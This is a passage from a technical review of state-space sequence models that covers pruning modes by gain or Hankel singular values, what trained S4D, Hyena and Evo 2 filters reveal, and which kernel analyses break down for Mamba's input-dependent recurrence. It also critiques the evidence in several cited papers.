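| Pathfinder | 30% | 95.15 | 94.45 | 71.38 | 57.20 |
| Path-X | 30% | 98.41 | 97.95 | 90.90 | 69.21 |

The comparison somewhat favours LAST, because Gwak and colleagues set each deletion rate to the highest they tested at which LAST lost less than one point. But the gaps on Pathfinder and Path-X are too large for this choice to explain fully.

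The proof that the scores limit the damage from deleting modes has two errors. It assumes that the slope of the GELU never exceeds 1, but the slope reaches about 1.13. It also bounds the energy of a sum of modes by the sum of their energies, which fails when modes overlap. For example, two copies of the mode 0.9^n each have a peak gain of 10. Deleting both can remove a signal with up to 400 times the input's energy, but the bound gives 200. The correct bound is the square of the sum of the gains. Neither error affects how the method ranks modes within a layer.

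The Hankel singular values differ from this score mainly because they account for overlap between modes. For a single mode, the Hankel singular value is |r|/(1−|λ|²), which is between half its peak gain and its full peak gain. In the kernel 0.9^n + 0.91^n, however, the H-infinity scores are 100 and 123, so LAST would rate both modes as important. Deleting either one roughly halves the response to a constant input. The Hankel values show that one mode is enough if its pole and residue can be refitted. A pruning rate therefore does not estimate how many modes a kernel needs.

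Gwak and colleagues found that LAST mostly deleted modes that decay fast or oscillate fast. The score is partly responsible, because fast decay makes 1/(1−|λ|) small and, under zero-order hold, a high continuous frequency shrinks the discretised B. They also found trained frequencies above 1,000, which alias for any step size above about 0.003. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* suggests that models have surplus modes because the right timescale is unknown before training, so the usual initialisations spread the poles over a wide range of frequencies.

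*AIRE-Prune* (2026) replaces the peak gain with the total energy of a mode's impulse response, and presents this as a typical case instead of a worst case. The choice can reverse the ranking, as the kernel 0.5^n + 0.01·0.999^n shows:

| Measure of a single mode | Formula | 0.5^n | 0.01·0.999^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-infinity score | \|r\|²/(1−\|λ\|)² | 4 | 100 |
| Impulse-response energy | \|r\|²/(1−\|λ\|²) | 1.33 | 0.05 |
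| Hankel singular value | \|r\|/(1−\|λ\|²) | 1.33 | 5.0 |

The slow mode has the higher H-infinity score and Hankel value, but the fast mode has more energy. Energy is the square of the H2 norm, so it measures a mode's typical contribution only when the input is white noise. If the input varies slowly, the slow mode matters more.

### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation uses the Hankel singular values to shrink a state directly. It first changes the state's coordinates so that the same number measures how strongly inputs drive each coordinate and how strongly that coordinate affects the output. These numbers are the Hankel singular values. It then deletes the coordinates with the smallest values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), which applies such methods while a model is still training, states the guarantee:

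```
largest gain error at any frequency  ≤  2·(sum of the discarded σ)
```

For the kernel 0.9^n + 0.91^n, which has a peak gain of 21.1, keeping one coordinate gives a gain error of at most 0.017. Replacing the kernel with the hand-picked 2·0.905^n gives a gain error of 0.058 at frequency zero.

Balanced truncation produces a state matrix that is not diagonal, but an analyst working on a finished model can usually diagonalise it afterwards without changing the kernel. Gwak and colleagues' objection, that diagonal SSMs need a diagonal matrix for speed and stability, is therefore weak for finished models. Numerical precision is a more practical concern. When Massaroli and colleagues tried balanced truncation on H3, Hyena and MultiHyena filters, the error sometimes rose as they kept more modes, and one MultiHyena layer showed signs of numerical instability. The guarantee allows some rises because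 it only limits the error. Deleting modes by peak gain from H3's diagonal SSMs gave errors that fell steadily.

Training can also produce kernels that need few modes. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) penalizes the Hankel singular values during training, then applies balanced truncation, using the sum of each layer's values to decide how many modes that layer keeps. The models remained accurate after heavy compression. A low count in such a model partly reflects the penalty, so it is weaker evidence of how many modes the task requires.

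### What a low mode count allows

If 16 modes, in eight conjugate pairs, reproduce a filter closely, an analyst can replace its weights with 32 real numbers, however long the filter is. The fit also provides poles and residues, so the formulas for time constants, frequency responses and composed paths apply to the filter. As with trained modes, the individual fitted modes are less reliable than their sum.

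The count measures how hard a filter is to build from decaying oscillations, not what the filter is for or how hard it is to understand. The flat filter in the hand-built induction example has a Hankel rank of 1, the lowest a nonzero filter can have, and its rank is the same when it only computes a running sum. A filter that copies the input from 1,000 steps ago is easy to describe in words, but its Hankel matrix has 1,001 singular values, all equal to 1, so no smaller state approximates it well.

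The theory also allows for every possible past input, while a trained layer receives only the signals the rest of the network produces. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) argues that a direction inside a network is worth keeping only if the data reaches it and the output depends on it, and that balanced truncation must be adapted before it applies to nonlinear networks. A mode with a large singular value may therefore be useless if its frequency never occurs in the layer's input or if later layers don't use it.

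A small fitting error can hide the loss of something the model needs. Fitting one mode to 0.5^n + 0.01·0.999^n by least squares, the method behind Laughing Hyena, gives roughly 0.5^n. The squared error is only about 3.5% of the kernel's summed squared weights, but the fit drops the slow tail, which dominates the response to a constant input. A later layer that has to detect whether a rare token appeared in the last 1,000 steps would fail without this tail, because its weights, between 0.01 and 0.004, carry the only trace of a token more than a few dozen steps back. Selecting the mode by Hankel value would have kept the slow one, which has the larger value. Choosing the number of modes by Hankel values and then fitting them by least squares therefore combines two different measures of error, which can favor different modes when the number of modes is too small.

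Errors also build up with depth. If each of 18 layers amplified its signal by 5% too much, a signal passing through all of them would end up 2.4 times too strong. Gates also multiply errors together. Either effect could have contributed to the failure on LAMBADA at 8 modes, because the model gets an example wrong if a wrong word scores even slightly higher than the right one. The practical safeguard is to run the shortened model on held-out text and on at least one task that requires exact answers, and to compare its output scores with the original's.

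## What trained filters have shown

Knowing how many modes a kernel has is not enough to know what it does after training. Researchers have studied this by plotting trained kernels, or by changing the model or the data and measuring accuracy again. Most experiments of the second kind retrain the model after each change, so they show what a task requires rather than what the original network used.

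### The pixel one row up

The clearest observations come from sequential CIFAR-10, in which a model reads a 32-by-32 colour photograph one pixel at a time, row by row, and classifies the object in it. The pixel directly above the current one is therefore 32 steps back. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* plots the kernels that S4D learns on this task. After the first few lags, they are close to zero except for clear peaks at multiples of 32. The large weights thus fall on the current pixel's neighbours in its own row and the rows above, much like the filters in the first layers of an image network.

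The spacing may come partly from the starting values as well as from the photographs. Under zero-order hold, the evenly spaced modes of S4D-Lin make the initial kernel repeat every 2/Δ steps at 37% of its previous size, whatever its residues are. If Δ is 2/32 = 0.0625, the kernel repeats every 32 steps, or one image row, so a large weight on the current pixel comes with weights 37% as large on the pixel above and 14% as large two rows up. With Δ drawn log-uniformly from the usual range, five or six channels in a layer of 128 should start within 10% of 0.0625. Training may only have to strengthen these channels rather than build a row detector from nothing.

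The model was then retrained with kernels of several shorter lengths. Accuracy held down to 32 coefficients and fell gradually below that, so the task does not need long kernels.

This result seems to clash with the plots. A causal kernel with 32 coefficients covers lags 0 to 31, so it stops one step short of the peak at lag 32. There are at least three ways to reconcile the two:

- Lag 31 is the pixel above and one column to the right. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a retrained kernel can use lag 31 almost as well as lag 32.
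- The model has four layers. A signal that goes back 31 steps in one layer and 1 step in another arrives exactly from the pixel above, and all four layers together reach 124 steps, nearly four rows.
- The retrained model may have found a different solution, for example one that relies more on texture along each row.

A one-layer model with 32 coefficients cannot access the pixel above, so it would distinguish the second explanation from the others. Setting the coefficients at lags 31 to 33 to zero in the original model, without retraining, would show whether it depends on its first peak.

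A second experiment kept only the first k SSM layers, replaced the later ones with identity mappings, and retrained the model. Almost all the benefit of mixing positions came from the first layer. This makes mixing positions across several layers less likely to matter in the full model, though a network with short kernels could still rely on it.

The paper also computed the peak gain (the H-infinity norm) of all 512 SSMs in the four-layer model. Only first-layer SSMs whose Δ fell within a narrow range had a non-negligible gain, and the paper describes the others as effectively inactive. The retraining experiment supports this for the deeper layers. For the remaining first-layer channels, the only evidence is the norm, which is a weak guide because the mixing matrix after the SSM can amplify a low-gain channel. Gwak and colleagues, pruning by the same norm, could remove only about a quarter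 of S4D's modes with little loss of accuracy, which is another reason not to equate low gain with no effect.

### Scrambled pixels

In another version of the task, the researchers applied one fixed random permutation to the pixels of every image. Accuracies, in percent, fell by about 25 points:

| Model | Row order | Permuted |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 91.8 | 65.0 |
| S4D-Lin | 90.4 | 64.5 |
| S4D-DFouT | 89.9 | 65.7 |

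The permuted images contain the same information, and a fully connected network would learn equally well from either version. A fixed kernel cannot, because the pixel above is now at a different lag for every position. The drop therefore shows that these models depend on a regular layout, but not that their kernels are short, since a long fixed kernel would have the same difficulty. S4D-DFouT, which spaces its modes evenly over all frequencies, scored only 1.2 points higher than S4D-Lin, and the paper counts this as a task on which its initialisation did not help.

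### How far the locality result extends

*Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* concludes more broadly that state-space models often do well on the Long Range Arena by exploiting local structure, that even the hardest tasks need only receptive fields much shorter than the input, and that the field needs new benchmarks. The evidence is strong for photographs and weaker for other data.

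On Path-X, a model reads a 128-by-128 image and decides whether a dashed path joins two circles. The trained kernels have a period of 128 steps, again one row. S4D-Lin was known to fail on this task when Δ was initialized between 0.0001 and 0.01. According to the paper, matching a row requires Δ to be at least 2/128, or about 0.016, which is above this range. Raising the upper limit to 0.1 brought accuracy to 96.0%. This is a good test of the row explanation because the theory predicted which change would work.

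However, the wider range added channels with short memory without removing those with long memory. At Δ = 0.0001, the initial time constant is 20,000 steps, longer than the whole image. The kernel plots don't rule out long kernels, because they show only the average absolute weight over all channels for the first part of the lags. A slow tail would lie outside the plot, and averaging would dilute a few long kernels. The paper reported shortening the kernels on CIFAR-10 but not on Path-X.

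I also expect the two tasks to differ, because local texture can be enough to identify a frog in a photograph, but whether two circles are connected depends on the whole path between them. If every kernel reached back four rows, six layers would reach back 24 of the 128 rows, and the network would have to combine evidence from farther apart when it pools over positions. That may be possible, but I would want to see the truncation experiment before accepting that Path-X is a local task.

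The inputs to ListOps, a task of nested list operations, have no rows, and neither they nor the trained kernels showed peaks at particular frequencies or offsets. The S4D models' accuracy of about 60% on this task therefore needs another explanation.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art for ECG Analysis through Structured State Space Models*, Mehari and Strodthoff (2022) reached a similar conclusion about heart recordings without inspecting any kernels. They trained a four-layer S4 model on electrocardiograms and varied the length of the input window. For every window length, they averaged test predictions over ten windows that together covered the recording. Performance peaked with windows of 2 to 3 seconds, which is 200 to 300 steps at 100 samples per second. The convolutional networks they trained for comparison peaked at the same lengths, so the limit seems to come from the task and not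 from S4's kernels. Three seconds contain three to five heartbeats, and most of the conditions in the dataset affect every beat. They expect that long recordings with sudden rhythm changes could behave differently.

### Low frequencies and the starting values

In *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied which frequencies the filters can tell apart. They trained S4D to estimate the strengths of three superimposed waves and found it much more accurate for the slowest wave than for the fastest. They define frequency bias as a frequency response that varies more at low frequencies than at high ones, which is different from having a low gain at high frequencies. The direct term D passes every frequency equally, so it can carry fast signals but cannot distinguish between them. On sequential CIFAR-10, removing D reduced an S4D model's accuracy by less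 than 2%, while removing the recurrence made it fail completely.

The usual starting values favour low frequencies. Chen and Chen calculated the frequency of the fastest mode in each channel of an S4D-Lin model with a state size of 64 and the usual range of Δ. It is below a tenth of the highest possible frequency in 25% of channels, below three tenths in 49%, and below six tenths in 64%. The same calculation implies that in another quarter of channels the fastest mode passes the limit and aliases to a lower frequency. These figures come from the initialisation, so they apply to trained filters only if training leaves the frequencies roughly where they started.

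Yu and colleagues argue that it does. They derive the gradient of the loss with respect to a mode's frequency y:

```
∂Loss/∂y = ∫ (∂Loss/∂G(s)) · K(s) ds
```

Here G(s) is the response at frequency s, and K(s) shrinks at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies. The mode's gradient depends mostly on errors near its own frequency and very little on errors far above it.

They illustrate this with a single trainable mode and a target response that has a large peak at frequency −50, a peak 25 times smaller at +50, and faint ripples near zero. When the mode started above 24.5, it moved to the small peak, because that peak was close enough to outweigh the larger one. When it started at a low enough frequency, it moved to the large peak. When it started in between, it got stuck in the ripples, although they were only 5% as high as the small peak.

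For a real model, Yu and colleagues trained S4D on sequential CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and recorded the average change in each group of parameters, relative to its starting value:

| Parameters | Average relative change |
|---|---|
| Imaginary part of A (frequency) | 1.43% |
| Real part of A (decay) | about 1,000-fold |
| Product of B and C | 118% |
| D | 89% |

They emphasise the first row, but I find the second just as interesting. The real parts start at −0.5, so an average thousandfold change means values around −500. With Δ = 0.01, such a mode lasts about one step, compared with 200 steps at the start. A few extreme modes could account for most of that average. Even so, training clearly changed the kernels by altering how long the modes last and their weights, but it barely changed their frequencies.

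The 1.43% figure doesn't show that the discrete frequencies stayed the same, because the table leaves out Δ, which is normally trained too. The figure is also relative to frequencies that go up to about 100, so a 1.43% shift moves the fastest mode by 1.4. That mode's peak has a half-width of only 0.5 at the start, so a small percentage shift can still move a mode off a narrow target.

The pole plots in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* avoid the first problem because they show the discrete eigenvalues λ, which already include Δ. After training on sequential CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of S4D-Lin still lie in spiral-like clusters, and those of S4D-DFouT keep their original arrangement over half the unit disc. This evidence comes only from inspecting the plots, but it agrees with the claim that the initial layout of frequencies persists.

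### Changing the bias on purpose

Yu and colleagues also tested two ways to change the bias. One multiplies the imaginary parts of A by a factor α at the start of training. The other multiplies the frequency response by (1 + |s|)^β throughout training, which also makes the gradients more or less sensitive to high frequencies. The ordinary S4D model has α = 1 and β = 0.

They trained S4D without D to reproduce photographs of faces, then added stripes to the test images. In row order, horizontal stripes are a slow signal and vertical stripes a fast one. The table shows how much more of the slow noise than the fast noise got through, as a ratio:

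| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 45 million | 120,000 | 174 |
| α = 1 | 490,000 | 17,600 | 57 |
| α = 10 | 97,000 | 607 | 6.4 |
| α = 100 | 3.2 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The ratio of 17,600 for the ordinary model reflects the data as well as S4D's bias, because faces consist mostly of slow variation and a model must pass it to copy them well. But the photographs were the same in every cell, and changing only α from 1 to 100 made the model favour fast variation instead. The starting frequencies therefore affect what the trained filters pass.

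Whether a different bias improves accuracy depends on the task. On sequential CIFAR-10, S4D did best with α = 4 when β was 0, and with β = −0.5 when α was 1. The first setting extends the filters to higher frequencies, while the second gives high frequencies less weight. Yu and colleagues consider these results compatible because α determines which frequencies the model can learn and β determines how strongly it learns each one. With both settings tuned, their S4D averaged 88.26% on the Long Range Arena, against 84.89% for the original S4D and 87.46% for S5. Part of the gain could come from tuning two extra settings, and Yu and colleagues took the original S4D figures from its paper instead of retraining the model.

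Chen and Chen treat scaling by α as equivalent to changing the range of Δ. This is right for the frequencies, but Δ also changes the decay per step and α does not, so the two changes produce different kernels.

In a more targeted version of the experiment, they scored each frequency before training by how well its power separates the classes, then placed the first layer's modes at the highest-scoring frequencies. This mainly sped up training. With 2.15% of the training data for handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, the model reached 80% accuracy after 20 epochs on average instead of 34, but after 100 epochs the difference in accuracy was only 0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With about a fifth or more of the training data, the method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.7% to 69.4%.

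The ordinary model's recovery on the digits seems to conflict with the view that a badly placed mode rarely reaches a useful frequency. But the theory is about a single mode, and a layer with many channels may already have modes close to any frequency the task needs. The worse result on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, because concentrating the first layer on a few frequencies reduces that coverage. I think the evidence supports the modest claim that initialisation largely fixes the available frequencies and training selects among them.

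### New sampling rates

Changing the sampling rate at test time tests trained filters more directly and requires no retraining. The S4ND image models lost accuracy in such tests until Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the fast modes, but the loss is much smaller in other domains. Mehari and Strodthoff trained S4 on heart recordings at 100 samples per second and tested it at 500, adjusting only the step size. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over the labels, was 0.9417 at the original rate and 0.9416 at the new one. Their model had a state size of only 8, so it had few fast modes that could alias. They also found no advantage in training at 500 samples per second, which suggests that little of the useful signal is fast.

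Speech lies in between. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* reports accuracy in classifying 35 spoken words for models trained at 16,000 samples per second and tested at 8,000. S4D-Lin fell from 96.3% to 91.6% and S4D-DFouT from 96.1% to 93.9%. Some of this loss comes from the recordings, because halving the rate removes or distorts everything above 4,000 Hz. But both models received the same degraded sound, so the 2.3-point gap between them at the lower rate probably reflects their filters.

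### The same layer in different architectures

The surrounding network also affects the kernel a layer learns. Ravikumar and colleagues trained small models to detect security vulnerabilities in Chromium and Debian functions, using at most 256 tokens per function. Each model had a single feature block, followed by max pooling over positions and a classifier. Four of the six blocks contained an S4D layer, either alone or after another operation. The State Memory Replay (SMR) version multiplied the output of a short convolution by the original token embeddings, then passed the result to S4D.

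The dominant frequency of the S4D kernel ranged from 0.18 cycles per token with S4D alone to 0.02 after SMR. Because SMR also gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 88.0, Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that S4D alone learns only short-range dependencies and that SMR improves performance by letting it capture long-range ones.

The performance half of this argument is weak. Of the 22,734 functions, 20,494 are not vulnerable, so always answering "not vulnerable" would be 90.1% accurate, while no model exceeded 88.3%. Lower accuracy alone is not strong evidence against the models, because the training loss gave extra weight to the rare vulnerable class, which trades accuracy for more detections. But the reported F1 scores are less informative than they look. Recall equals accuracy for every model, which happens when each score is an average over both classes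 weighted by their size. Under this average, always answering "not vulnerable" would get an F1 of 85.5, and the six models score only 86.2 to 88.0.

If the test set has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the reported accuracy and precision determine how many vulnerable functions each model found. The last two columns below come from that calculation, which also reproduces the reported F1 scores to within about 0.01 points:

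| Feature block | Dominant frequency | Accuracy | Reported F1 | Vulnerable functions found | F1 on vulnerable functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | none | 87.6 | 87.7 | 38% | 0.37 |
| Depthwise separable convolution | none | 87.1 | 87.6 | 43% | 0.40 |
| S4D | 0.18 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 34% | 0.34 |
| Convolution + S4D | 0.14 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 46% | 0.38 |
| Depthwise + S4D | 0.086 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 24% | 0.29 |
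| SMR + S4D | 0.02 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 36% | 0.38 |

The model that does best on vulnerable functions has only short filters and no S4D layer. Among the S4D models, the one whose kernel has a dominant frequency of 0.14 has the lowest reported F1, lower than the one with the highest frequency, 0.18. On vulnerable functions, the 0.14 model ties with the model whose kernel has the lowest frequency. The exact values would change with a different mix of classes, but I see no sign here that a lower dominant frequency helps.

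The differences are also small for a test set of about 2,270 functions. At an accuracy near 88%, the standard error from sampling alone is 0.7 points, and Ravikumar and colleagues do not report results over several random seeds. The 1.2-point gap between SMR and S4D alone amounts to about 27 functions.

The observation about the kernels is more interesting, but it rests entirely on inspection. As the frequency measures showed earlier, a low dominant frequency does not establish a long memory. The spectral entropies, between 3.79 and 4.21, also suggest that none of these kernels is a simple low-pass or band-pass filter. Even the lowest, 3.79, is the entropy of a spectrum spread evenly over 44 frequencies. With max pooling, a short filter that fires anywhere in the function can also determine the answer without any long-range kernel.

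The SMR kernel also differs from the others in its input, which consists of products of nearby tokens. Multiplying two fast signals can produce a slow one, so a slow kernel is not surprising. Truncating all the S4D kernels at 20 tokens and counting how many detections are lost would test the long-range claim without interpreting a spectrum.

### Language and DNA

The filters of a Hyena language model changed visibly during training. Poli and colleagues plotted the long filters of an 18-layer model with 153 million parameters before training and after 130 billion tokens of the Pile. They describe the trained filters as a collection of low-order filters with a similar structure. Massaroli and colleagues later confirmed that the filters of such a model are low-order by distilling each one into fewer than 32 modes. The evidence that the filters are similar comes mainly from the plots. Hyena's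 design favours this similarity, because one small network produces all the filters in a layer from the same hidden features.

Poli and colleagues also trained models with differently initialised filters, and perplexity varied by up to 5%, several times the gap between their 355-million-parameter Hyena model and a transformer. Models whose filters started out too smooth trained more slowly and ended up worse. The number of position features and the frequency of the sine activations control the smoothness. With 8 feature frequencies and low-frequency activations, the initial filters pass roughly the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Raising the activation frequency tenfold lets them cover all of it.

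Surprisingly, starting the filters close to the shapes that training usually produces also made the model worse. A filter's trained shape is therefore a poor guide to how to initialise it. Poli and colleagues suggest that Hyena's advantage over other long convolutions may come from filters that are easier to optimise, which would fit this result. The result also matches the finding that S4D did best on CIFAR-10 with its initial frequencies spread four times wider than usual. In both cases a broad initial spectrum helped, even though the trained Hyena filters were simple.

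The long filters in the DNA model Evo 2 are sums of real exponentials. If all the decay factors are positive, these filters cannot oscillate, and their response changes rapidly only near frequency zero. Detecting the three-base rhythm of protein-coding DNA would need a response that stands out at one third of a cycle per base. That selectivity would then have to come from the short filters (the longest can put weight on lags 0, 3 and 6), the medium filters, the gates or the attention layers. This is a deduction from the architecture, and testing it would require extracting the trained short and medium filters and measuring their gain at that frequency.

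## Which analyses fail when the kernel depends on the input

The filters in Evo 2, like all the kernels discussed so far, are fixed after training. Mamba instead computes most of its recurrence parameters from its input, so it has no single kernel to extract. Most of the earlier tools therefore either fail or describe only one text at a time. The main exception is the analysis of how the state decays, which an analyst can still do from the weights by measuring distance in a unit other than tokens.

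### Unrolling Mamba's recurrence

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start with a diagonal SSM and replace three of its four parameters with functions of the current input. Let e[t] be the vector of all channels at position t, and u[t] its entry for one channel. For that channel, the layer computes

```
Δ[t] = softplus(w·e[t] + b)
B[t] = W_B·e[t]
C[t] = W_C·e[t]
x[t] = exp(Δ[t]·A)·x[t−1] + Δ[t]·B[t]·u[t]
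y[t] = C[t]·x[t]
```

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), is always positive. A is a diagonal matrix of N negative numbers that are fixed after training. The factor Δ[t]·B[t] is the small-Δ approximation of zero-order hold. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) uses the same form. Each channel has its own A and Δ, but all channels share B and C.

Starting from an empty state, substitution gives

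```
x[0] = Δ[0]·B[0]·u[0]
x[1] = exp(Δ[1]·A)·Δ[0]·B[0]·u[0] + Δ[1]·B[1]·u[1]
```

and so on. The weight of input s on output t is therefore

```
W[t,s] = C[t] · exp(Δ[t]·A) ··· exp(Δ[s+1]·A) · Δ[s]·B[s]
```

If Δ, B and C were constant, this would reduce to C·A^lag·B, with the discrete matrices in place of A and B. In Mamba, the last factor depends on the token at s, C[t] depends on the token at t, and the product of exponentials depends on every token from s+1 through t. The same pair of tokens at the same distance can therefore have very different weights if the text between them differs.

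"Token" is slightly imprecise here. In a Mamba block, the input passes through a linear map, a short convolution and a SiLU (the function z·σ(z)) before it reaches this layer, so e[t] contains information from a few earlier tokens. In deeper layers, e[t] can contain information from the whole text up to t.

### Decay in accumulated Δ

All the exponentials contain the same A, so the exponents add. Let τ[t] = Δ[0] + … + Δ[t] be the accumulated Δ. Then

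```
W[t,s] = sum over n of  C_n[t] · exp(A_n·(τ[t] − τ[s])) · Δ[s]·B_n[s]
```

The text between s and t affects the weight only through one number, the accumulated Δ, so the order of the intervening tokens does not matter.

Take a mode with A = −1. Ten tokens with Δ = 0.1 add up to 1, so exp(−1), or 0.37 of the state, is left. If one of the ten has Δ = 2 instead, the total is 2.9 and only 0.055 is left. That one token does as much erasing as twenty ordinary ones. Gu and Dao prove that with a single mode, A = −1 and B = 1, zero-order hold turns the layer into a classical gated recurrence:

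```
x[t] = (1 − g[t])·x[t−1] + g[t]·u[t],   g[t] = σ(w·e[t] + b)
```

The gate g is 0.095 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.86 at Δ = 2, so the token with Δ = 2 overwrites most of the state.

The list of time constants that described an S4D layer still applies, but in units of accumulated Δ instead of tokens. A mode with A_n = −4 has a time constant of 0.25 units in every text, which corresponds to 2.5 tokens where Δ is 0.1 and 250 tokens where Δ is 0.001. The ratios between the time constants of modes in the same channel are also fixed, so a mode with A = −2 always retains the square of the fraction that a mode with A = −1 retains. In the examples above, it would keep 0.14 and 0.003 of its state.

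If B and C were constant and only Δ depended on the input, the layer would apply an ordinary kernel to irregularly spaced data. S5 does this with irregularly timed measurements, but it receives the intervals with the data, whereas Mamba computes them from the tokens.

The Selective Copying task shows why this helps. A model has to reproduce a few tokens that appear at random positions among noise tokens, so the lag between a token and its copy varies. If the noise tokens have Δ near zero, they neither erase the state nor write to it, and the distance between two relevant tokens in accumulated Δ stays the same however much noise lies between them. In Gu and Dao's tests, S4 without gates scored 18.3%, Hyena 30.1%, H3 57.0% and Mamba 99.8%. The selective layer without gates scored 97.0%.

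Gu and Dao conclude that elementwise gates are not a form of selection, because they do not act along the sequence and cannot change the spacing between tokens. The scores support this for trained models of that size. They do not show that gated convolutions cannot recall by content, since the hand-built operator with a flat filter performs induction at any distance.

### The tools one by one

The verdicts below are for the selective layer without the rest of the block. "Per input" means an analyst runs the model on one text, records Δ, B and C at every position, and treats them as constants.

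| Tool | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single impulse response | Fails; survives per input as one response for each position | The weights depend on tokens that an impulse test leaves out |
| Superposition | Fails; survives per input | Changing the input also changes Δ, B and C |
| Toeplitz form | Fails, also per input | Equal lags can have different weights; only the zeros above the diagonal remain |
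| Frequency response | Fails; approximate per input where Δ, B and C barely change | An oscillation does not come out as the same oscillation |
| Hankel mode count | Survives per input in altered form, as a bound at each position | The past acts through N numbers, but there is no single Hankel matrix |
| Path kernels from weights alone | Fails; survives per input | The matrices of later layers depend on what earlier layers produced |
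| Decay rates | Survive in altered form | A is fixed, so rates are constant per unit of accumulated Δ |

If the maps that produce B and C have no bias, C[t] is zero wherever the input is zero, so an impulse test gives an output of exactly zero at every position after the impulse. A layer with a long memory would appear to have none. With biases, the test measures the response to an impulse followed by zeros, which is a poor guide to how the layer processes real text.

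Superposition fails for both Mamba and Hyena, but their outputs scale differently with the input. If a Mamba layer has one channel, a constant Δ, and B[t] and C[t] both equal to u[t], its output is a sum of products of three inputs. Doubling the input then multiplies the output by eight, as in an order-2 Hyena operator. When Δ also depends on the input, doubling the input no longer multiplies the output by a fixed power of two. The layer still passes the shift check from the extraction code, because zeros placed before the input leave the initial state at zero. An analyst who ran only that check could mistake a selective layer for a convolution.

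Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, write the selective layer as a lower-triangular matrix and call it a convolution kernel. The name is misleading because the entries along a diagonal generally differ, so a fast Fourier transform cannot apply the matrix. Gu and Dao therefore compute the layer as a recurrence, using a parallel algorithm in place of S4's convolution.

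The frequency response requires linearity and constant weights, and Mamba has neither. If B[t] is proportional to u[t], an oscillation at 0.2 radians per step enters the state squared, as a constant plus an oscillation at 0.4. Holding Δ, B and C at their recorded values removes the squaring, but the gain still changes from position to position. Frequency analysis also reveals less than it does in S4D, because Gu and Dao use real A by default and a real mode cannot oscillate. They used complex values only for one set of audio experiments. In a complex-valued model, the angle of a mode advances by a constant amount per unit of accumulated Δ, so its period in tokens changes with the text.

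To count modes, an analyst can split the sequence after any position p and compute the singular values of the block of W that maps earlier inputs to later outputs. This block has rank at most N, because earlier inputs affect later outputs only through the N numbers in the state. However, its singular values apply only to one text and one split. The theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein guarantees a shorter recurrence with a known error for a single fixed kernel, but not for all texts at once.

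The usual sign of redundancy also disappears. In a fixed layer, two modes with the same eigenvalue merge into one. In a selective layer, two modes with the same A contribute

```
(C_1[t]·B_1[s] + C_2[t]·B_2[s]) · exp(A·(τ[t] − τ[s])) · Δ[s]
```

and the sum in brackets generally cannot be reduced to one product, because the two modes can respond to different tokens. Gu and Dao's experiments agree with this. A language model whose 16 modes per channel all started at A = −1/2 reached a perplexity of 8.85, against 8.71 when the rates started at −1, −2, …, −16. Training may have separated the equal rates, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

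In a second, more direct experiment, raising the state size from 1 to 16 improved perplexity only from 9.88 to 9.81 when Δ was selective but B and C were constant. With B and C also selective, the same change improved perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71. The extra modes helped mainly when the input could write to them and read from them separately, which a count based on decay rates ignores.

Path expansion runs into the problem that Elhage and colleagues met with attention. The matrix of layer 2 depends on the output of layer 1, so the product of the two layers' matrices changes with the input. One possible remedy is to hold the selection values fixed by multiplying matrices recorded on a single text, but the result applies only to that text. This also leaves out the paths by which layer 1 changes the Δ of layer 2, which may be how one layer controls what another remembers.

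Some information can still be read from the weights in the first layer. Without the short convolution, e[t] would depend on only one token, so every token would have a fixed Δ in each channel. An analyst could then list the tokens that erase a channel's state without running any text. With the short convolution, Δ depends on a small window of tokens. Listing every possible window is impractical for a vocabulary of 50,000, but a window of four DNA bases has only 256 possible contents.

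### Bounded and unbounded degree

Each term of an order-2 Hyena operator multiplies three inputs, regardless of their distance or the inputs between them. In Mamba, the number of factors grows with distance. Even if each exponential exp(Δ[k]·A) and the softplus in Δ[s] were replaced with linear approximations, the contribution of input s to output t would have degree t − s + 4, or 104 at a distance of 100 steps. Each of the t − s decay steps contributes one factor, as do C[t], Δ[s], B[s] and u[s].

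A power series for the exact decay also has a limited range. With A = −1, the factor exp(−softplus(z)) equals the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^z), whose series around zero converges only for |z| < π, as in a GLU. The lower limit, z = −π, corresponds to Δ = 0.042. Gu and Dao initialise Δ uniformly between 0.001 and 0.1, so about 40% of channels start outside this range. Expanding around another point would avoid this, but the coefficients would then depend on which values of z are typical. The form with accumulated Δ is exact and much shorter, but it is not a polynomial in the inputs.

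Gu and Dao's ablation shows what it costs in accuracy to make only some of the parameters selective. They trained language models of about 350 million parameters:

| Parameters computed from the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

The models in the first three rows have a constant decay per token. Their selective layers are fixed kernels with at most one input-dependent factor before or after them, so the methods for gated convolutions apply. The best of these models is 1.27 points worse than the full model. A constant decay may account for less than this gap, because the ablation does not include a model with selective B and C and a fixed Δ.

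### What one selective layer can compute

Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, describe the same structure in continuous time. They write the state Z as the solution of

```
dZ = A·Z·dω + B·dξ
```

where ω and ξ are functions computed from the input. In S4, ω is simply time. In Mamba, ω rises at a rate that depends on the input, so it plays the role of accumulated Δ.

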